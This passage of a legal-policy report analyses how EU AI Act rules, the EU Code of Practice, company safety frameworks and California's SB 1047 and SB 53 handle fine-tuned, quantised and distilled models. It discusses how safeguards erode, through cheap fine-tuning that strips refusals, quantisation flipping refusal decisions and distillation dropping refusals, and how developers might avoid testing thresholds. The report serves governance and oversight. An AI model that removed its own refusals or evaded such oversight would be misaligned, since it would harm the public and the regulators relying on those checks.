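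If the original provider cannot foresee modifications above the one-third threshold, it presumably should foresee at least some smaller ones and include them in its own risk assessment. For an open-weight model with systemic risk, that would mean considering fine-tuning by third parties. The Commission's guidelines do not state such a duty.

A modifier below the one-third threshold has no duties as a model provider, but it may have other duties if it builds a product. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that a company building an agent on someone else's model must obtain the provider's documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. These risk-management duties are part of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed.

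### Quantised Copy and Modified Open Model

The company that made Modified Open Model used about 0.03% as much compute as was used for the base model. Including the compute Teacher used to write the fine-tuning text would raise the figure to 0.08%. The company is not a provider. The open-weight developer and Teacher's developer don't become providers of the modified version either, and each is responsible only for its own model.

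Suppose a third party, rather than Teacher's developer, makes Quantised Copy by rounding Teacher's weights and running 8 × 10^17 FLOP of calibration. Even the fallback figure is four million times higher, so the third party is not a provider on the compute test. The copy has no new capabilities and probably performs slightly worse than Teacher, which counts against treating the third party as a provider on the broader test. The opposing argument is that a model that runs on cheaper hardware can reach more people, and the Act's definition of systemic risk does refer to a model's reach.

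Hacker and Holweg would also treat a company as a provider if it puts its own name on a general-purpose model. They draw an analogy with Article 25, under which a company that puts its own name on a high-risk AI system takes over the provider's duties. A company selling Quantised Copy under its own brand would then be a provider even if it had trained nothing. The Commission did not adopt this view in the guidelines. The Act's ordinary definition of a provider also counts against it, because it requires a company to have developed the model, or had it developed, and to market it under its own name.

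Teacher's weights are private, so a third party could get them only by agreement or theft. An agreement would let Teacher's developer set conditions for the copy. If the weights were stolen, the developer would have to report the theft, because the AI Office counts the exfiltration of a systemic-risk model's parameters as a serious incident.

### Who is the provider of Student?

If another company trains Student from random weights, the one-third rule should not apply, because that company has not modified Teacher. It has developed its own model, and it becomes a provider under the ordinary definition once it places Student on the EU market. Applying the rule would leave Student with no plausible provider. Student's training took 0.4% of Teacher's compute, so its maker would not qualify, and Teacher's developer, which may never have heard of Student, would hardly qualify either. Hacker and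 Holweg likewise conclude that a student made by a different company is a new model, even if its behaviour closely matches the teacher's. Their example is DeepSeek, the Chinese developer suspected of distilling some of its models from OpenAI's.

Student's maker has to document the whole model. Recital 109 does not limit its duties, because there is no earlier model whose documentation the maker could add to. A company that fine-tuned the base of Modified Open Model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP would have no duties as a provider, despite using more than twice as much compute as Student's own training.

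The guidelines are less clear if Teacher's developer makes Student itself. One could read them as placing Student in Teacher's lifecycle, because the Commission names distillation as one of its reasons for understanding "model" broadly, and Student came after Teacher's pre-training and depended on it. One could also read them as making Student a new model with its own lifecycle, because a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run. The developer trained Student from random weights on 15 trillion tokens to build general capabilities, which matches the Commission's description of such a run.

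If Student counts as part of Teacher, it is a systemic-risk model regardless of its own compute, and the developer must assess its risks and secure it accordingly. But the developer can extend Teacher's existing documentation and needs no separate notification. If Student counts as a new model, it needs its own documentation and training-data summary, but the systemic-risk duties apply only if its cumulative compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. As the previous chapter showed, it probably exceeds that threshold if it was trained on Teacher's soft labels, but usually doesn't if it was trained on text Teacher generated.

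Whether a modified model counts as new can also affect its compliance deadline. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission applies this grace period to such a model's entire lifecycle. If Teacher had been on the market early in 2025, its developer could claim the extra time for a Student released in 2026 only if the two count as the same model.

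For Student, the second reading is better. The lifecycle rule covers later development "of the model", and training Student changed none of Teacher's weights. Treating the two as one model would also make the compute count contradictory, because Teacher's training compute would be included in Student's total as its own pre-training but excluded as a parent model's. The first reading is more convincing for a student that began as a pruned version of Teacher, because that student was developed from Teacher's weights. The Commission has not clearly rejected either reading, so a developer that relies on the second to avoid systemic-risk duties takes some legal risk.

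### Is compute the right test for a modification?

The main objection to the one-third rule is that even a small amount of training can do serious damage. Hacker and Holweg point to research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a small dataset causes broad, unexpected changes in a model's behaviour. They also imagine an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the law does not treat that organisation as a provider, the organisation has no duty to assess the result, and the original provider did not do the fine-tuning. Removing a model's safeguards by altering its weights also takes little compute.

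One proposal would keep the one-third threshold but add "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong, borrowed from engineering. A modifier whose review found major risks would become a provider even if it had used almost no compute. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The proposal addresses the April draft, but its objection applies equally to the final rule.

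Their proposal addresses a gap, but it gives up some of the certainty that makes a compute test attractive. Two careful companies could review the same fine-tuning project and disagree about whether its risks were major. A reckless company might skip the review, and the Commission would have to discover the model some other way. Hacker and Holweg would also extend the review well beyond what most people would call modifying a model, to system prompts and to databases that a model consults while answering, neither of which changes the model's weights.

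Another approach is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, worked this out in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would test the original and the modified model in four cognitive domains, record a capability level for each, and add up the differences:

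d = Σ |oᵢ − aᵢ|,

where oᵢ is the original's level in domain *i* and aᵢ is the altered model's. Above some value of d, the altered model would count as new. They prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes add up. If one company raises a model's level in one domain by half a point and a second company does the same in another, the sum is one point, while the largest difference is still half a point. A regulator could use the sum to catch a chain of modifications that each stay below the one-third threshold.

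The study also considers comparing individual answers. Two models take the same multiple-choice tests, and the evaluator calculates

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected figure is the agreement between two unrelated models of the same accuracy. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would, and 1 means both always put all their probability on the same option. A model compared with itself can score below 1 if it spreads its probability over several options, so a regulator would have to allow for this when setting a limit.

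Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles because general-purpose models do many things and answer-by-answer scores depend heavily on the choice of test. They admit that a profile may miss a model that has improved at only a few tasks. That is a serious weakness for safety, because those tasks might include designing a pathogen. A profile would probably also miss the hate-speech model, since such fine-tuning changes what a model tends to do more than what it can do. The researchers suggest adding these tendencies to the profile but leave the details to later work.

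Testing every modified model would be expensive, so the study also looks for cheaper indicators that predict behavioural change. Compute and data work as indicators for fine-tuning and distillation but not for quantisation, where the number of bits is more informative. In a proposed experiment, researchers would compress several models to eight, six and four bits, measure the change in their profiles, and set a limit on bits if the results were regular enough. This limit would give regulators a usable test for Quantised Copy, which the one-third rule cannot provide. The study sets no thresholds, which it treats as a matter of policy, and it does not represent the Commission's views.

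The definition of a modification may also matter for product liability. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, a company that substantially modifies a product can be liable as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also count as a new manufacturer. But the Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a modifier who stays below the one-third threshold cannot assume that a court would use the same test.

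### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can still designate a model with a low compute total as having systemic risk if its capabilities rival those of the most advanced models. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the number of parameters, the size of the dataset, the training compute and the types of input and output, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. They also include benchmark results and the model's reach. A distilled student model would not stand out for its parameter count or training compute, so a case for designating it would have to rest on its benchmark results and number of users.

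Hacker and Holweg argue that a model distilled from one above a compute threshold should be presumed to have the required capabilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission has not adopted that presumption and would have to show that each model has those capabilities.

The European Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A student model that matches last year's best model may therefore fall short this year, although it is no less dangerous than its teacher was. Hacker and Holweg disagree with this reading and want a fairly stable standard, based on the capabilities of the most advanced models when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Their reading is more consistent with the Act's compute threshold, which does not rise automatically with the state of the art. Distilled models often arrive some time after their teachers,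 so the choice between the two readings could decide whether designation is of any use for them.

A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and every six months after that. Designation is harder to apply to a model like Modified Open Model, whose maker is not a provider. The systemic-risk duties fall on providers, so the Commission would first have to show that the fine-tuning had significantly changed the model's capabilities or risks, even though it used very little compute.

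The Commission has been able to designate models since August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* records that the scientific panel, whose alerts can lead to a designation, met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026. Enforcement has so far focused on other matters. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported a first test over incidents at AI laboratories. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, which might alert it to disputes over modified models. By early December 2026, the Commission appeared to have published no designation of a model below the compute threshold and no decision applying the one-third rule to a modifier.

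## Safety testing of derived models under the EU Code of Practice and company policies

Compute helps determine whether a model is classed as a systemic-risk model, but the provider's duties after that depend on what the model can do and how it behaves. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to evaluate these models, and thorough evaluation is slow and expensive. A developer with a dozen variants of one model would rather test the original thoroughly and assume that the others are no more dangerous. The Act has no rule on when that is acceptable. The closest thing to a rule is an appendix to the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and the large developers also have their own policies.

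### Versions and models under the Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. Signing is optional, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), founder of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and Meta as the main company that did not sign. The chapter's chairs said they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it, in a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

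Before releasing a model, a signatory carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, tests the model for each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Every assessment covers four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The signatory then sends the AI Office a Model Report with the results and its reasons for releasing the model.

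The EU Code of Practice never mentions distillation or quantisation, but a derived model can avoid some safety testing in two ways, depending on whether it is a version of an assessed model or a separate model.

In the glossary, one model may have many versions, such as versions fine-tuned for different purposes or fitted with different safeguards. A new version does not automatically need a new assessment. The signatory must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined", such as a material change in the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) or its affordances (what its tools, computing power and setting allow it to do). If the change is deliberate and the signatory intends to release the changed model, it must complete the new assessment before release, but it need not repeat earlier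 work that is still valid.

Signatories also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, for instance after a certain time or amount of training compute. These tests can be automated and do not have to meet the Code's usual standards of rigour. Most updates probably get only a light test of this kind before release.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

For separate models, Appendix 2 of the Code allows a signatory to compare a new model with a "safe reference model". Under the final text, the reference model does not have to be a parent of the new one, and being a parent is not enough to qualify. An earlier draft seems to have tied the comparison to parentage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used the heading "Safely derived models" in its sample safety framework for the third draft. In its sample for the final Code, the heading is "Similarly safe or safer models" (METR,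 2025).

A signatory makes the comparison separately for each risk. It begins by establishing that the older model qualifies as a reference:

1. The older model was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the full assessment with acceptable results and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The signatory knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the signatory's own models, and for any model on which the signatory has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the weights.
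3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks unacceptable.

The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

1. The signatory foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
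3. The signatory knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

The signatory must leave a wide safety margin where it is unsure of its measurements or knows little about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do all the work it skipped.

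The date rule is generous because it lets a model released in early 2025 serve as a reference without any assessment under the Code, provided the signatory sees no reason to think it unsafe. The rule for newer models is stricter and probably prevents chains of comparisons. If a developer skipped part of a model's assessment, the assessment is incomplete, so that model should not become the reference for the next one. Otherwise a developer could accept a minor increase in risk ten times in a row and end up with a model much riskier than the one it had tested.

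A signatory that meets the conditions is free of four duties:

| Duty | What the signatory may skip |
|---|---|
| Testing before release | Evaluation by independent outsiders |
| Monitoring after release | Free access for outside evaluators, including to the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Six-monthly updates | The regular report on its most capable models and the reassessment behind it, if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
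| Publication | A public summary of the Model Report |

All other requirements still apply, including incident reporting and the Model Report, which must explain why the comparison is valid. The Code also does not expressly waive the signatory's own testing. Campos describes a lighter burden. If a company trained Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, showed that Opus, the largest, was safe, and gave the other two similar safeguards, he says it would have "very few specific things to do" for Sonnet and Haiku. A recital does allow signatories not to repeat assessments that are still appropriate, and Appendix 2 refers to "reduced" parts of the assessment, so the drafters evidently expected less internal testing in such cases, though they did not specify how much less. A cautious company would run shorter tests on the smaller models and explain in its report why it shortened them.

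The Code has a separate security exemption that may matter more for small models. It does not require a signatory to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than at least one open-weight model, because a thief would gain little by stealing something worse than what anyone can download. Many distilled models will qualify because good open-weight models are easy to find.

### When the companies retest

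Of the policies from the three largest developers, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with derived models most directly. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The framework applies to a new or updated release if it could plausibly reach a threshold and no existing safeguards report addresses the resulting risks. OpenAI gives "distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability" as an example. Enabling fine-tuning of an existing model or publishing its weights can also bring it back under review.

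Under a footnote in OpenAI's framework, if OpenAI has found that a parent model does not reach High capability, models it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that parent normally need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. But a developer cannot notice an unexpected gain without testing for it, and the framework guarantees the standard automated tests only for models already within its scope. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

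The footnote also does not apply to descendants of a parent at High or above, which are now the important ones. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an unreleased model. OpenAI could not use the footnote's shortcut for cybersecurity on a small model distilled from Astra. The distilled model would not automatically take on Astra's status either, because the thresholds describe a model's capabilities, not its origin. OpenAI would have to judge the distilled model on its own capabilities, though it could reuse many of Astra's safeguards.

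The developer's incentives therefore depend on the parent model. If the parent is below a threshold, the developer can save the cost of testing the student by relying on the parent's results. When the parent is above the threshold, the developer has a reason to test the student, since a low result might free the developer from expensive safeguards. A regulator should examine the tests more closely in the second case because the developer gains if a test misses an ability. OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

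Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for a full "critical capability assessment" before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, the company first checks whether capability has changed materially, using the model's provenance, size, input and output types, and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is meaningfully more capable and the gain could undermine the earlier safety case. The company "may" run the same check on models that are not at the frontier.

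The risk-assessment section of the framework does not mention distillation, so the treatment of a student model depends on how it is classified. A student classified as a new frontier model would get the full assessment, one classified as a later version would get the check, and one classified as a non-frontier model might get neither. Including provenance in the check is sensible because a small model with a very capable teacher deserves more suspicion than its size suggests. But Google DeepMind does not explain how much weight it gives to provenance. As at OpenAI, safeguards depend on the capability level the model itself reaches.

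Anthropic has moved away from assessing releases one by one. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares company policies, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning. The compute threshold is a poor signal of when to test a distilled model, because the model's own training run may be tiny. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the substantial rewrite of the policy in February 2026. The earliest version tied capability levels to fixed sets of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put them in place.

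Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, the company instead publishes Risk Reports on the current safety of its models and the overall level of risk. It still links its planned safeguards to abilities. For instance, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse for systems that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make such weapons. A small model that cannot do this does not need them merely because a larger version can. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry add that a developer might supply one analysis for "a broad category of models" instead of a new one for each release. This is the clearest endorsement of inherited results in the three policies, although it concerns a future system of third-party oversight.

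Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly look for increases in capability. A version that is no more capable than the last but refuses fewer dangerous requests would not clearly trigger a new assessment under either policy, though OpenAI could treat it as a change that makes its safeguards report inapplicable. The Code is broader, since a material change in propensities is enough. It lets a signatory skip the six-monthly update only if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), the compliance document for the Code that OpenAI published in May, narrows the duty to update. Its exception omits propensities and affordances and requires only that capabilities "have not materially changed". OpenAI also relies on the "similarly safe or safer" exception. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but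 does not promise to.

### How a parent's results can mislead

A parent model's test results can understate or overstate the danger of a derived model. The most familiar problem is the loss of refusals. Developers train a large model to decline dangerous requests, but a student learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals. A developer who wants a small model for mathematics and programming will send the teacher questions on those subjects, which the teacher would normally answer. If the teacher does refuse some, the developer may discard those refusals along with other unhelpful answers. The student then learns to solve problems without learning to decline dangerous requests.

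Other safeguards are separate from the model's weights. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include classifiers that screen conversations, restrictions on who gets access, and teams that look for attacks. If Anthropic offers a smaller model through the same service, it can apply these protections to that model too, but a student model that another company trains on the same teacher's answers has none of them.

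A student may also be more dangerous than its teacher in a narrow field. One reason is specialised data: a developer could add a large collection of security research to what the teacher wrote. Another is price. Student has a fortieth of Teacher's parameters, so it can make forty attempts at a task for the computation that Teacher needs for one. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

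1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose Teacher finds a working attack on a piece of software in 20% of attempts and Student in only 2%. With forty attempts, Student's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Student looks ten times weaker on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but an attacker with a fixed budget would prefer it if forty attempts with Student had the same price as one with Teacher. This assumes that the attacker can easily recognise a success, which is often true of software attacks and rarely true of biology. Student's advantage would also usually be smaller in practice, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes and its attempts are therefore not fully independent. To account for the general problem, the Code calls for signatories to consider the computing resources available when a model is in use.

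The opposite error is to treat a weak student model as if it were as capable as its teacher. Strict biological safeguards have no benefit on a model that cannot help anyone make a weapon. Users are still worse off when it refuses legitimate questions about infectious disease, and the screening may cost more to run than the model does. OpenAI and Anthropic are right not to apply a parent model's safeguard level automatically to every model derived from it.

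Compression creates a subtler problem, because it can change whether a model refuses a request. Rounding the weights slightly changes the probability of every token. This makes no difference when one token is far more likely than the rest, but it can when two are close. Suppose a cleverly worded request leads Teacher to give 52% to a token that begins a refusal and 48% to one that begins an answer. A small shift can reverse the order. If the software always picks the likelier token, Quantised Copy then starts to answer the request that Teacher refused, and later tokens tend to continue the answer.

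An average benchmark score can hide such reversals. If Teacher answers 850 of 1,000 questions correctly, and quantisation spoils 30 of those answers but corrects 28 others, Quantised Copy scores 84.8% against Teacher's 85%. Most developers would call the two equivalent, yet 58 answers have changed between right and wrong. Comparing the models answer by answer, as Pacchiardi and colleagues considered doing to identify new models, would reveal these changes. They hardly matter if they are spread over trivia questions, but similar changes among a model's refusals could matter a great deal.

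Fine-tuning is the least predictable case. Because of emergent misalignment, discussed in the previous chapter, even a developer who knows exactly what it added to a model may not know how the model's behavior has changed.

### Test everything, or inherit?

The main argument for letting variants inherit test results is that testing takes time. The Code's drafters considered at least 20 business days appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most risks. At 20 days each, a developer that released twelve variants a year and tested them one after another would need 240 business days, nearly a full working year. OpenAI cites its increasingly frequent releases as a reason for relying on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies. Qualified external evaluators are also scarce, and the Code has an exemption for signatories that search for one and cannot find one. If the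 twelve variants are alike, evaluators would learn more by spending the year on the most capable one.

The argument for relying on a parent model's test results is strongest for dangerous capabilities. Testing whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen may require experts, laboratory work and studies with human participants. If a very capable parent can't provide that help, a compressed copy is unlikely to, and a few cheap benchmarks can catch most exceptions.

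The case for skipping tests is much weaker for refusals and other safety behaviour, which change more easily and take little compute to test. Suppose Teacher refuses 99% of a set of dangerous requests and a developer wants to know whether Quantised Copy refuses only 98%, which would double the failures. The developer would need about 2,300 requests for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. At 500 tokens per answer, generating Quantised Copy's answers takes about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, about as much as making the copy. A second model can do most of the grading, so there is little excuse for skipping a test of this size on any release.

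A sensible rule would therefore let developers inherit the results of expensive capability studies but require a fresh test of safety behaviour every time. The comparison in Appendix 2 of the Code does almost the opposite. A new model must score "lower than or equal to" the reference on the benchmarks, which makes sense if a high score means a dangerous ability. But on a test of refusals, where a high score is good, a model that had lost all its refusals would pass. Only the condition on differences between the models could then catch the loss, and it covers only differences the signatory knows about. The Code's general testing rules do require signatories to check that safeguards work, including against attackers who fine-tune the model. How far that requirement applies to a "similarly safe" model depends on how much internal testing a signatory may skip, which is unsettled.

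### Quantised Copy and Student under the Code

If Teacher's developer makes Quantised Copy, the copy is a version of Teacher and the developer can rely on most of the existing assessment, but it has to check whether anything has changed materially. The copy's capabilities are the same, apart from a possible slight loss. Its propensities may have changed, so the developer should test its refusals. Whether its affordances have changed depends on how it is released. If customers reach the copy through the same service as Teacher, little changes except the price. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone with enough memory can run the model without screening and train away its refusals. That would undermine a safety case built on controlled access, and the developer would need a new assessment before release. The developer should also consider security, because the smaller file is easier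 to steal.

Treating the copy as a separate model has much the same result. Teacher qualifies as the reference model once the AI Office has its report, and the copy should pass the benchmarks easily. Because the two models are nearly identical, some of the copy's scores will be higher than Teacher's by chance, which is presumably why the drafters allowed a margin of error.

Student may not be covered by the Code at all. As a separate model trained on Teacher's text, it usually stays below the threshold for systemic risk, in which case the Code doesn't require its developer to test whether it has dangerous abilities or no longer refuses harmful requests. If Student is a systemic-risk model, whether its developer can rely on Teacher's test results depends on who that developer is.

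| Case | Does the chapter apply? | Can the developer rely on Teacher's assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised Copy, made by Teacher's developer | Yes | Yes, unless behaviour or access has changed materially |
| Student, trained on Teacher's text with most samples kept | No, if it is a separate model | The question does not arise |
| Student, made by Teacher's developer with soft labels | Yes, if soft labels count | Yes, risk by risk, after benchmarks and a check for differences |
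| Student, made by another company that kept one text sample in twelve | Yes | Hardly, without Teacher's weights and records |

Teacher's developer could probably show that Student is similarly safe for most risks. Cyber offence would be the hardest risk to show this for because of the forty cheap attempts, and a Student with extra training in security might fail the comparison on that risk while passing on the other three. Publishing the weights would again change the analysis, because people could then misuse Student on private hardware, which isn't possible with a closed Teacher. At 16 bits the weights take up 20 gigabytes, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

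An outside company that bought Teacher's text doesn't know Teacher's architecture or the details of its safeguards, so it cannot readily use Teacher as a reference, however closely Student resembles it. The company could instead use one of its own older models, if Student scored no higher than that model on the relevant tests and met the other conditions. Otherwise, it has to assess Student in full. This is reasonable because the company cannot know which of Teacher's dangerous abilities were tested, or which of its refusals did not carry over to Student.

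## California: from "covered model derivatives" to the frontier model definition in SB 53

California's legislators tried to put their rules on derived models in the statute itself, whereas most of the EU's are in guidelines that the Commission wrote after the AI Act passed. In August 2024 they passed Senate Bill 1047, which defined "covered model derivatives" and would have made the developer of the original model responsible for many of them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no category for derivatives, so its effect on them depends on how one reads its definition of a frontier model.

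### What SB 1047 counted as a derivative

Under SB 1047, a "covered model" was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Teacher would have qualified. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 FLOP, its training cost about $168 million. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an archived copy of the final text, lists four kinds of derivative:

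- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with post-training modifications other than fine-tuning, such as access to new tools
- a copy that someone has fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations
- a copy combined with other software.

A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. This compute threshold was fixed, whereas the EU's is one-third of the compute used to train the original model. It equaled 30% of the compute used to train the smallest possible covered model, but 12.5% of the compute used to train Teacher.

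Read literally, the third category covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that sum buys about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, so the category would have missed all the cheap fine-tuning that can strip a model of its refusals. It might even have missed Quantised Copy, because calibration adjusts weights using data, which is how the bill defined fine-tuning. The cost condition was probably a drafting mistake. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described the category in July without it, and an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the threshold for new covered models without one. The legislature seems to have added the $10 million condition to both definitions, although it makes sense only in the definition of new covered models.

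Student would have fallen outside the definition for a different reason. Every category of derivative required a copy of a covered model, and Student's developer trained it from random weights. The bill did require developers to consider whether a covered model could help someone create another covered model in a dangerous way, but Student was far too small to be a covered model.

### Who answered for derivatives

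The developer of the covered model had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. If they did, it could not release the model. Any contract that shifted its liability to users was void. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, or about $17 million for Teacher.

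Developers of open-weight models objected that they would be liable for changes made by strangers. A company that sells access to a closed model can cut off a customer who misuses it, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The developers had good reason to worry because, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the early drafts counted a model's hazardous capabilities even if they appeared only after fine-tuning.

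Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it in response. The fine-tuning threshold shifted responsibility to anyone who retrained a model on a large scale. In the final text, the duties to shut models down, secure them and report incidents applied only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The remaining duties mostly required reasonable care, and the bill covered only harms that the developer's work had caused or materially enabled.

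These changes addressed only part of the objection. Fine-tuning usually takes 1% of pre-training compute, which for a model of Teacher's size would be less than a tenth of the threshold. If the $10 million condition was a mistake, the original developer would in practice have remained answerable for nearly every fine-tuned version. A fair argument for that result is that only the original developer decides whether to publish the weights, and it can test beforehand how easily others could remove the safeguards.

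In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could overlook smaller ones that were just as dangerous. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee also quotes his complaint that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), the Institute for Law & AI's comment on the group's draft, warned that distillation was among the developments that could make compute thresholds obsolete.

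### The frontier model definition

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The enacted text, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose "foundation model" trained using more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". A California developer therefore cannot lower its total by training with integer arithmetic, whereas the EU guidelines leave open whether integer operations count. The total includes the original training run and any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

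A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started training a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that the legislature raised this figure from $100 million in response to the bill's opponents.

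Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, covering basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that one incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

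Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and include summaries of their risk assessments in their transparency reports. They must send summaries of the risks from using their models internally to the state, normally every three months. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of these rules, but only from large developers. The law firm Latham & Watkins observes that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, imposes no downstream liability.

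### Is a student a modification of its teacher?

SB 53 does not mention distillation, so Student's compute total depends on whether distilling Teacher is a "material modification" of a "preceding foundation model". Teacher came before Student, but Student's developer applied nothing to Teacher and left its weights unchanged. The clause's two examples, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, both change an existing model's weights. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. It is more natural to treat Student's training as an original run, which took 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

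The bill's history supports this reading. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill. In the Act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

The distillation method, which can decide Student's status in the EU, makes no difference in California. Even if Teacher's forward passes count as part of the computing power used to train Student, soft labels for all 15 trillion tokens bring the total to only 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Student would need soft labels for about 116 trillion tokens to reach the 10^26 threshold. The existing Student could exceed it only if the compute used to train Teacher also counted. That compute does count for a student that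 began as a pruned copy of Teacher, because its developer modified a preceding model. Its total is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which makes it a frontier model.

Curl (2025) warns in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a small model with frontier capabilities. He suggests that officials may need to count the teacher's compute, but accepts that it would be hard to trace.

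A company that makes both models escapes fewer obligations than Curl implies. Training Teacher makes the company a frontier developer even if it never sells Teacher, whereas EU law may not cover a model that stays off the market. A large company would still have to publish a framework and assess the risks of using Teacher internally, presumably including its use to train other models. But the assessment need not cover what Student might do after release, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by incidents involving a frontier model. Its whistleblower provisions use a broader definition that includes any foundation model. A safety employee who thought Student could cause a catastrophe could therefore warn the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate, even though it had no duty to assess Student.

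A company that trains Student on text it bought from Teacher's developer has no duties under SB 53 unless it has trained a frontier model of its own.

### Adding up two companies' compute

Curl also thinks a company that fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model probably has to count the compute used to train the base model, which he sees leading to an awkward result. Airbnb, for example, extensively uses Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might become a frontier developer. Alibaba has not disclosed Qwen's training compute, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure whether it had.

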